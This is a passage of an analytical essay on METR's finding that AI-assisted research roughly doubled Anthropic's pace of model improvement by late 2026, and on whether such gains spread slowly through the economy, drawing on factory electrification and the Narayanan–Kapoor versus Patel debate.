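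Mowshowitz quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. From October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering its other evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

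METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, and thinks other causes probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025. The 80 per cent is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI contributes 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI the rate would be about 1.2, and AI would account for roughly 38 per cent of Anthropic's current progress.

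Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its conclusions, but Cotra, who works at METR and took no part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continued acceleration to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

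There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. The team still disagreed about how to interpret the data.

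The estimate of 1.9 may be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better by comparison. The estimate would be too low if further automation of research tasks raised the pace again, which METR thinks could happen.

Hanson doubts that there has been a meaningful acceleration. He mentions other explanations, including a one-off jump, a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning, and Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out the shift towards reinforcement learning, because a company can change how it uses its computers without buying them any faster. But after a one-off jump, progress should return to the old rate, and METR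 believes Anthropic was still improving its models at the faster rate in October 2026. The next few models will be a better test than any argument about the past year.

### Do Anthropic's own figures conflict?

Anthropic and its staff have given figures from 1.5 to 12 for how much AI helps. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Those estimates came from informal Slack polls, and METR considers them very weak evidence. For the company as a whole, Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in September, when it released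 Claude Opus 5.5, and later 1.7 with a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

AI can speed up individuals a lot while speeding up the company only a little, and Cotra estimates how the two relate. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add. Suppose better algorithms used to supply half of all progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, algorithms must improve three times as fast, since ½ × 3 + ½ = 2. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. In her model, progress grows with the square root of labour, so she squares that range and concludes that AI must multiply researchers' labour by 4 to 9. She raises her estimate to about 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes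 faster.

This is close to the 12 that the staff reported, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation assumes that progress grows with the square root of labour. If it grew with the cube root, the same reasoning would require 8 to 27 times the labour, before any allowance for harder ideas.

The share of research that Claude "leads" doesn't directly measure speed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led under 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest no faster than before, the whole would take 74 per cent as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Any further speed-up has to come from help with work that people still lead. This fits what METR heard at Anthropic, that AI mostly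 assists researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions.

Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. If newer models rate Claude's contribution higher than people would, or than older models did, some of the rise from 1 to 26 per cent comes from biased ratings. This possible bias is a good reason not to treat the index as a measure of independent research ability, though it would have to be very large to explain the whole rise.

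The hardest statements to reconcile are about whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR saw. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also said the speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was therefore accurate, but it gave readers the impression of a much smaller speed-up.

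Most of the remaining differences come from dates and from which models each estimate includes. In Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released. Both figures lie well within METR's confidence interval.

The doubling matters because Anthropic has made it a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. That baseline is more demanding than METR's, which is an average over about a year and a half. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra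 thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

### Diminishing returns and rising costs

Even if AI doubles the pace of research today, that may not make progress keep accelerating. Naam argues that AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability speeds up research less than the last, and that faster progress will take exponentially more money and computing power. In September, he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. METR's evidence counts against that last point, but according to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in pace.

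The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of it costs more than the last. For example, a company that triples its research spending and doubles its progress is moving faster but paying 50 per cent more per unit. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

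Whether AI research leads to explosive progress depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let A be the quality of AI software and L the amount of research labour, and suppose A grows at a rate proportional to L^½ × A^−β. The exponent β measures how fast the difficulty rises as the software improves. The exponent ½ on labour is Cotra's assumption. Now suppose AI does all the research, and the amount of labour grows in proportion to A because better software gets more work out of the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(½ − β). If β is below ½, each improvement speeds up the next, and progress explodes. If β is above ½, progress slows down unless developers keep adding computers. If β is exactly ½, the growth rate stays the same.

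Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows only that β is above zero, but what matters is whether it is above ½ (or whatever exponent labour really has). Nobody has measured β or that exponent well. Smith thinks only time will tell. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in this conclusion.

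The most dramatic forecasts assume that the acceleration will compound. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's figures on who leads its research. He projects that Claude will lead it by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Both forecasts extend very short records. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent took six months and probably covered the tasks easiest to hand over. These extrapolations are a good reason to take a fast outcome seriously, but they can't reliably predict when it would happen.

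### Data that only deployment supplies

Reed's objection would apply even if automated research worked perfectly. He thinks a data centre full of brilliant AI researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, would produce a "Goodhart Singularity", in which models improved rapidly on the company's own tests but not at most work elsewhere. He argues that people and machines get good at most things only through practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs.

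For most work, such as negotiating with investors, the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing it. Reed compares training a model on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is the main exception, because the code programmers publish is the work itself.

One reply is that future systems will need much less data. AI Futures gives the example of teenagers, who learn to drive in a few months. Reed answers that even an enormous gain in efficiency is useless when the relevant data doesn't exist. He is right about facts that nobody knows yet, such as whether customers will buy a new product. But a new employee also starts without data about the job and learns by doing it. A machine that could learn equally well at work would need to enter the workplace, but it wouldn't need years of recorded practice first.

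Reed doubts that isolated researchers could build such a learner, because they would have no varied, real problems on which to compare learning methods. This argument is less convincing than the rest of his case. Developers could test a method outside real jobs, on unfamiliar games, new programming languages or old scientific problems. A method that worked on all of these might well work in an office, though nobody knows whether it would.

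Simulation might also get round the shortage, and Patel's automated engineers would have to use it to create most of their practice tasks. Reed sees a warning in software, where simulation should be easiest. On SWE-bench, a test built from real programming problems, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Business is harder to simulate, because success depends on what customers want. A simulated market contains only the preferences its designer gave it, and real customers often don't reveal theirs until someone offers them a product.

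This argument is strong for sales, politics and strategy, but much weaker for bookkeeping or checking contracts, where firms already have records of past work and the standard of success changes slowly. AI companies could train models to do many such jobs if firms shared their records. Reed expects the owners of these records to have more power than they realise, and suggests that AI companies may enter industries themselves, one at a time, to get the data.

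If he is right, slow adoption delays capability as well as economic effects. Firms would hold back because AI can't yet do the work, and AI can't learn the work until firms use it. This would make it hard to separate the slow-diffusion view from the missing-capability reading. Progress could still be quick in industries where one company both builds the AI and runs the business.

### What a strong loop would change

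Narayanan says his framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a discontinuity, so evidence about this loop is unusually important for his forecasts. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and the motors did not help design better ones during that time. If new AI systems arrived every few months, learned unfamiliar jobs on their own and did much of the integration work, there would be little reason to expect adoption to be as slow as it was for electricity.

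METR's findings don't yet meet that condition. They are good evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster at well-specified tasks, where AI was already strongest. If the loop grows stronger but stays within such tasks, mathematics, software and computer security will change very quickly while most other work changes at roughly the historical rate. Hanson expects this outcome. He thinks that even if AI's skill at mathematics and coding exploded, AI would take decades to spread through the rest of the economy.

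We could better judge whether he is right if a model became much better at a job for which nobody had built practice tasks or collected records, or if it learned a job on site about as quickly as a new employee. A further rise in Anthropic's index would not settle the question. Until a model does either, METR's findings justify forecasting faster progress in programming and mathematics over the next year, but hardly any change to forecasts of total employment or output for that year. Forecasts for the 2030s depend more on the loop, which has many more years to strengthen and spread, so past rates of diffusion deserve less weight in them.

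## How a capability becomes an economic effect, and what slows it

A model that can do a job in a test has no effect on the economy until someone builds a product around it, people learn to use the product, and firms change how they work to take advantage of it. Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast of slow change on this sequence, which they expect to take decades even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. Interest in their ideas surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In a follow-up essay for AI as Normal Technology, they called the surge strange, because neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.

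### The four stages in software engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from capability to economic effect into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan illustrated all four stages with software engineering in his July 2026 keynote, which he published in AI as Normal Technology.

The methods are language models, which keep getting better at writing code. A model on its own only produces text, so companies built coding agents, products that let a model open files, edit a program and run its tests. Early adopters began with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and accepts more or less whatever the model writes. They found it worked poorly for software that customers rely on, and developed more careful ways of directing agents.

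Adaptation means changing firms, jobs and whole industries to suit the technology. Narayanan speculates that if agents could write ten-million-line programs without serious bugs, billions of people would have less reason to share one program. Each team might have its own, and much of the work of making software might move from software companies to the firms that use it.

A capability can also be delayed at the product stage. Nearly a year after the release of the first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose dramatically with GPT-5, which selected automatically when to use this reasoning. OpenAI could fix that problem alone with a software update, but adaptation often requires many organisations to agree. That is why air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

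Narayanan bases his claim that adaptation takes decades on the history of earlier technologies, because no industry has fully adapted to AI yet. His main example is the electrification of factories.

### How factories came to run on electricity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David (1990) thought it was too early to be disappointed. He pointed out that people in 1900 were about as far in time from Edison's first power stations as his readers were from the first microprocessors. In 1900 electric motors supplied about 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, and they took roughly twenty more years to reach half.

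Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) explains what factory owners were doing in the meantime. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, and one breakdown could stop a whole floor. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, motors in the basement turned the old shafts, and one motor drove 1,200 looms.

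Replacing the engine saved little because energy was a small part of the cost. Even owners who went further and gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft typically used only 20 to 25 per cent less coal. Fuel was 0.5 to 3 per cent of a product's cost, so they cut that cost by only 0.1 to 0.75 per cent.

The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. This usually cost more to install, because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's busiest moment. But it let owners arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, run cranes where the belts had been, and repair one machine without stopping the others. Manufacturers reported 20 or 30 per cent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers, according to a Columbia professor's 1901 summary. These firms had chosen to electrify, so the figures probably overstate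 what an average factory would have gained. Still, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have switched even if electric drive had needed several times as much power.

Engineers therefore knew about the benefits two decades before most factories had them. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the delay largely to old factories that still worked and that owners could not profitably replace. Machines also had to change, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their products to unit drive. Factories were also slow to buy electricity from utilities. Its real price began to fall quickly after about 1902, but in 1909 most factory motors still ran on power generated on site, and utilities became the main supplier only during the next ten years.

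By 1929 motors supplied about 78 per cent of the power for machinery, and productivity had surged. In the three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1 per cent a year faster than the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5 per cent a year faster. The improvement occurred in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few unrelated inventions.

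The surge probably had another common cause besides electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright think this change in the labour market gave employers better reasons to keep experienced workers and reorganise their jobs, and that it and electrification reinforced each other. The date of the surge therefore depended partly on war and immigration law, so forty years is a poor estimate of how long a new technology inherently needs.

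A later paper, David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), adds an arithmetical reason why gains come late. Suppose a new method cuts costs by a fraction c, and a share f of production uses it. Average cost is then 1 − cf of its original level, and productivity grows at a rate of c × (df/dt) / (1 − cf). If adoption follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, f rises fastest when it is one half. The denominator is still shrinking at that point, so productivity growth peaks slightly later, at about 54 per cent adoption if c is 25 per cent. Even if every factory gained the full benefit as soon as it switched, productivity would therefore grow fastest only after more than half of production had switched.

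### What speeding up part of a job achieves

The same small-share problem limits any technology that speeds up only part of the work. Suppose AI does a share s of a job k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The job now takes (1 − s) + s/k of the old time, so the whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

If AI makes half the work in a job go ten times as fast, the whole job goes 1.8 times as fast. If that half goes a hundred times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.98 times as fast, and speeding up that half further can never double the job's speed. But if AI makes nine tenths of the work go ten times as fast, the job goes 5.3 times as fast. Beyond a certain point, making a model useful for more tasks therefore speeds up the job much more than improving it at tasks it already does well, which adds very little.

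Truck drivers do much more than drive. In their Knight Columbia essay, Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy, who points out that drivers also inspect the truck twice a day, secure and monitor the freight, make repairs and handle paperwork, and may spend hours waiting for a loading bay. Even if a system could drive perfectly on the highway, someone would still have to do this other work.

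The formula assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, but it may not. If speeding up half the job with AI creates extra checking that takes a tenth of the whole job's original time, the overall speed-up falls from 1.8 to about 1.5.

Reorganisation can have the opposite effect, and electricity is the best evidence of this. Devine estimates that driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, and probably nearer a twentieth. Free power could therefore have raised output per dollar by at most 11 per cent, and more likely by about 5. Yet manufacturers reported gains of 20 to 30 per cent, because electric motors let them change the rest of the production process. The formula's limit applies only when a technology is dropped into an otherwise unchanged workplace. It is therefore a bad argument that AI's effects will always be small, but a fairly good one for Narayanan's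 view that the largest effects will have to wait for adaptation.

Narayanan and Kapoor used a similar calculation in 2025 to show that many people can adopt a technology but use it very little. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. If it saved a quarter of those hours, labour productivity rose by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent.

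These figures describe the chatbots of 2024, before coding agents became common. They depend on the share of hours, the saving per hour and the way of working all staying fixed, and on people using the time they saved to produce more. If people had used chatbots for 20 per cent of work hours, the same saving per hour would have given a gain of 5 per cent. Like the bottleneck formula, the calculation leaves out better quality and new products.

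AI Futures objects that hours of use are a poor measure of how much a technology matters. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet Amazon has changed retail. The objection is fair when applied to AI's importance in general, but it doesn't affect the estimate for 2024 much, because saving a quarter of a few minutes still saves very little time.

### Why each step takes time

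Some of the delay is time spent finding errors before they hurt anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. A person can check the few inputs they chose for a simple model, but a complex model may depend on information that won't be available when it is used. Epic's sepsis tool had this fault, missed cases, and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

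Companies that skip the testing may suffer setbacks later. Cruise put self-driving cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of Waymo's lead, though a handful of companies is too few to establish this.

Ordinary office work has a milder version of the problem. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a fifty-step task without a mistake 61 per cent of the time. That may be good enough for a research summary, which a reader can correct or throw away, but not for a purchase. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with Cotra, Narayanan says research agents have been more useful than shopping agents because their mistakes do less harm.

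If a firm has people check everything AI produces, its speed depends mostly on the checkers. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. AI drafts it in one minute, an employee checks it in 20, and a quarter of the drafts are so bad that the employee has to write the report from scratch. The average report then takes 1 + 20 + 15 = 36 minutes, a saving of 40 per cent. Making the drafts instant would save only one more minute, while eliminating rewrites would save 15. More reliable drafts and tools that make checking easier can therefore save much more time than faster drafting. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that firms which insist on human approval for every action will usually end up with people who approve without looking, or lose business to less careful rivals. They suggest audits, automatic monitoring and limits on what an AI system can access or change.

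Integrating AI into an organisation is slow because much of what the organisation knows isn't written down. An AI system may have to learn it separately in each firm, and privacy rules may stop firms from sharing the data that would let it learn faster. A product built on an AI model also needs a lot of ordinary software around the model. Social media companies use very general learning methods to choose what to show people, yet their recommendation systems can need around a million lines of conventional code.

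Suppliers have an incentive to help customers with integration. OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and with farmers directly, on uses such as advice about pesticides. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and gave them free engineering help for much the same reason. AI can also write some of the connecting software itself, an advantage Detroit Edison didn't have, so integration may get easier faster than the other steps do.

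Firms must also invest in new skills and new ways of working before they benefit, which can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units a week, and ten of them move to redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. Official statistics would count a new machine as investment, but they mostly leave out reorganisation and retraining. If the redesign later raises output to 120 units, measured productivity jumps. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

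David made a similar argument about computers, and added that firms waste some of this investment on ideas that fail. Poor productivity figures therefore don't show that a boom is coming, because a firm that spent the same money on a useless technology would have the same dip in productivity without the recovery.

Finally, some knowledge comes only from experiments on people or institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor give drug testing and economic policy as examples, and think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let anyone scale up such experiments quickly. AI Futures, which expects future systems to learn more from each observation, points out that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day. A system that learns much more from each conversation might use them to understand society. This is plausible for questions the conversations contain evidence about, but not for the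 long-term effects of an untried drug.

Narayanan's tests are more practical. He told Cotra that it would count against his view if skills AI learned in games or simulations carried over to open-ended work. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team could make an agent reliable enough for shopping or planning a wedding. This would hold even if the agent were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall quickly.

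### Whether the fastest adopters set the pace

AI Futures thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have paid too much attention to the most cautious users, and that the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. It considers the sepsis tool an outdated example from the 2010s, when a hospital had to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff before anyone could use a predictive model. A doctor can now open a chatbot. AI Futures cites one study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Many people use AI this way without their employer's permission, sometimes against its rules.

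This is strong evidence that institutions can't stop people from trying AI, and it badly weakens any forecast that assumes they can. It is much weaker evidence of a large economic effect, because individual use avoids only the early frictions. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan may make fewer mistakes, but probably sees about as many patients as before. The hospital would need to change its staffing and insurance before AI could see patients on its own, and the law might have to change too.

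Aggressive firms could still force others to change by taking their customers. This is easiest where anyone can start a company and customers can switch, as in much of the software industry, and harder in medicine, where a new hospital needs licences, buildings and contracts with insurers. Electrification had aggressive adopters too. Utilities found it easier to sell power to firms building new factories than to those that already generated their own, and some small manufacturers got electricity for the first time. But average productivity stayed low until the 1920s because the old factories kept running.

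The argument is stronger for a few key users. AI Futures cares most about AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, whose decisions can have effects far out of proportion to their numbers. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own models. In one survey, 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. AI Futures also points to press reports that the Trump administration may have used a chatbot to work out its 2025 tariffs, though the government denies this. If the reports were right, one short conversation would have affected world trade while adding almost nothing to hours of use. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI well before late 2026, the date for such deals in AI Futures' own scenario. The contracts are evidence of serious interest, but they don't show how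 much the armed forces rely on AI.

Cotra explained to Narayanan why people can draw such different conclusions from these cases. He is asking when AI will have changed nearly every job, which depends on the slowest adopters, while she is asking when it will first have an explosive effect somewhere, which depends on the fastest. She worries especially about harmful uses, because criminals don't wait for regulators or worry about what customers want. Both could be right, since a dangerous cyberattack or a sudden change in AI research could come many years before a large rise in national output.

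Cotra also fears that AI companies will use their best systems almost entirely for their own research, so that the rest of the world notices little until the effects arrive all at once. Narayanan expects gradual effects outside the companies whatever happens inside them. But he said he would substantially change his mind if AI companies were quickly giving their systems broad authority, for example to lead teams, make purchases and move large sums of money. METR found that AI still mostly assisted researchers at Anthropic, which is well short of that kind of authority.

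AI Futures expects the laboratories, once they have superintelligence, to use it to persuade bureaucracies to remove obstacles. Like Mowshowitz's railway example, this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2026. AI Futures accepts that industrial uses face more barriers, particularly where firms need robots or have to refit factories.

### How far electricity is a guide

When factories adopted electricity, owners who replaced only the engine saved a little coal, while those who also rearranged the factory got much more output from the same workers. Similarly, firms that use AI to write the same reports for the same meetings will probably gain less than firms that change which reports and meetings they need.

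AI Futures would say that AI resembles a person more than a motor. A lawyer can use it much as she would use a paralegal, so her firm hardly has to change to benefit from it. This explains why individuals adopted chatbots so fast, and Patel expects rapid adoption for the same reason. But the abilities of 2026 systems are uneven in ways that a paralegal's are not, so a firm has to learn which tasks the systems can do unsupervised.

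The comparison between AI and electrification is weakest on old equipment. David and Wright blame the slow pace of electrification largely on factories that were too good to scrap, but few firms need to replace a building to use AI. It runs on computers they already have, and suppliers can deliver a better model overnight. A company can also try a new way of working for a month and then abandon it, which nobody could do with a new factory. If investment in existing factories caused most of the forty-year delay, AI should spread considerably faster.

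Personal computers are a reason not to expect AI to spread instantly. Like AI, they needed no new factories, but their gains were still slow to appear. According to David, owning one could cost a business ten times its purchase price, once training, support and maintenance were included. Even a business letter came to involve company templates, file servers, backups and someone to fix the printer. People got better-looking documents, but at first computers did very little to change how groups worked together. Part of the delay occurred simply because computers were still a small share of business equipment in the early 1980s. The rest suggests that habits and procedures can slow a technology down even when it doesn't require new buildings.

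Rapid improvement in AI may slow adaptation, because a manager who reorganises a department around this year's AI may have to do it again next year and might sensibly wait. By contrast, the main parts of a universal electricity system were in place by about 1903, so an engineer could design a factory around motors and expect the design to last. David complained that constant changes in software similarly kept users from settling into efficient routines. AI could make up for this by doing more of the reorganising itself, which motors could not do.

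David warned against using his comparison as a timetable. He estimated that the share of factory power from motors driving individual tools and machines grew by 26.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914, and that the comparable measure for computers grew by 26.4 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997. He thought this match was more likely a coincidence than a sign of the same underlying process, and he denied that a productivity surge had to follow.

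His caution applies even more to AI, because the causes of delay differ so much between industries. A new software company could plausibly reorganise around AI within a few years, because it has no old procedures to replace, can test most of its product automatically and answers to customers who can leave. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own staff, and some of its mistakes are irreversible, so it could quite believably take decades to adjust, even with much better models.

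## Whether the delay comes from friction or from missing abilities

A hospital may make little use of AI because its regulators and insurers hold it back, or because the AI isn't good enough at hospital work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks people choose the first explanation far too readily. He calls diffusion lag "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do most valuable work outside programming.

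### The argument from hiring

Firms hire people all the time, even though new workers know nothing about the firm's customers, files or habits. Patel argues that an AI with a person's abilities would be much easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and documents in minutes, and every copy could use what the others had learned. Hiring people is also risky, because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones and bad hires are expensive. A firm that had tested one AI worker could avoid that risk by running more copies of it. AI labour hasn't spread in this way, so he concludes that the models must be far less capable than human knowledge workers.

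He quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responding to the claim that new technologies take a long time to integrate into the economy. Byrnes asks how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial immigrant humans" manage to integrate immediately, and says that AGI will be able to do the same things they do.

*Big tech transitions are slow (with implications for AI)* suggests that AI will take decades to transform the economy, since agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries. This is a sensible way to forecast a tool, which does nothing until someone works out how to use it. Byrnes instead compares AI to a skilled immigrant, who looks for opportunities, notices what she doesn't know and asks someone. An AI that could do this would carry out much of its own diffusion.

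Patel thinks the most important missing ability is continual learning, which means getting better at a job by doing it. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model for that would be easy. Patel thinks this misses why people are worth hiring. The biologist does a hundred such tasks, they change from day to day, and nobody would build a training programme for each. A new human assistant would need only a few corrections to learn one. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel about the problem.

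Models learn a little within a session. Patel found that after he rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's next suggestions were good, but it lost this understanding when the session ended. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to a June 2025 essay by Patel, thinks users could avoid much of the problem by giving the model a set of good examples at the start. If so, the ability is missing, but users who make the effort can partly make up for it.

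Patel also points to revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. The gap was huge, but closer to three orders of magnitude, since Anthropic's revenue alone reached $9–10 billion in 2025 and OpenAI's was higher. Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI can do, because competition pushes prices towards costs, and Patel expects fierce competition between AI companies to continue. An AI that did a $100,000 job might sell for a small fraction of that.

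### What makes people easy to hire

People are easy to hire partly because others have already prepared them. Mowshowitz gives the extreme case of an American doctor, who needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a long residency that loses money without a subsidy. In many other jobs, he adds, a new employee doesn't make a profit for years. Friction also delays immigrants. A surgeon who moves abroad keeps her skill but may spend years requalifying before a hospital can let her operate.

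Firms also hire through institutions built for people, such as references, licences and employment law. A court can punish an employee who steals, and a professional body can expel a dishonest accountant. If the law doesn't make clear who pays for an AI worker's mistakes, a firm could reasonably refuse to use one even if it was as good as its staff. Another risk is that a fault the tests missed will be in every copy of a model, so all the copies may make the same mistake at once, unlike human clerks, whose mistakes differ and happen at different times.

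These replies are strongest for licensed professions. They explain much less about ordinary office work, which firms already buy from agencies and contractors they have never met. An AI company could sell finished market research on the same terms, under a contract that makes it responsible for errors. If its systems were as good as people, it would have a strong incentive to do so.

Dario Amodei gave a different reply when Patel put the hiring argument to him in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He pointed to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He said a developer at a large company could start using it as easily as one at a start-up, but large companies adopt it many months later because their legal, security and compliance teams have to approve it and someone has to set it up for everyone. Large companies and start-ups get the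 same product, so missing abilities can't easily explain the difference.

Amodei sells Claude Code, but this example is believable because a slow sale doesn't make him look good. It shows that friction can delay the adoption of a useful tool by months. That is much less than decades, but buying a tool is only an early step, and Narayanan expects the reorganisation that follows to take most of the time.

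Another objection is that AI may not need to resemble an employee. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter, Rohit, who asks whether firms could rearrange their work around the labour AI already provides. Mowshowitz thinks they would, and he expects the results to be transformative even if models never learned on the job.

The same delay can accurately be described as friction or as a missing ability. Suppose a model could run a firm's purchasing after three months of writing instructions, connecting databases and collecting examples. Narayanan would count those months as friction, because the model can do the job once someone has set it up. Patel would count them as a missing ability, because a capable person would have worked out most of the set-up alone. For a forecast, the label matters less than what would shorten the three months. If the next model needs only a week of set-up, the delay will shrink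 as fast as models improve. If the time is spent getting departments to agree on who may approve a purchase, a better model will help much less.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* also argues that regulation and entrenched interests could slow the adoption of even a very capable AI. But it adds that inertia may be a sign that AI is still inflexible, because a flexible system could adapt to the firm as a new employee does.

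### What Patel believes now

Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By November he expected it by 2030 and thought it could plausibly arrive in 2027.

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) again attributed AI's small effects today to current models' lack of basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He called the idea that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work "totally wrong".

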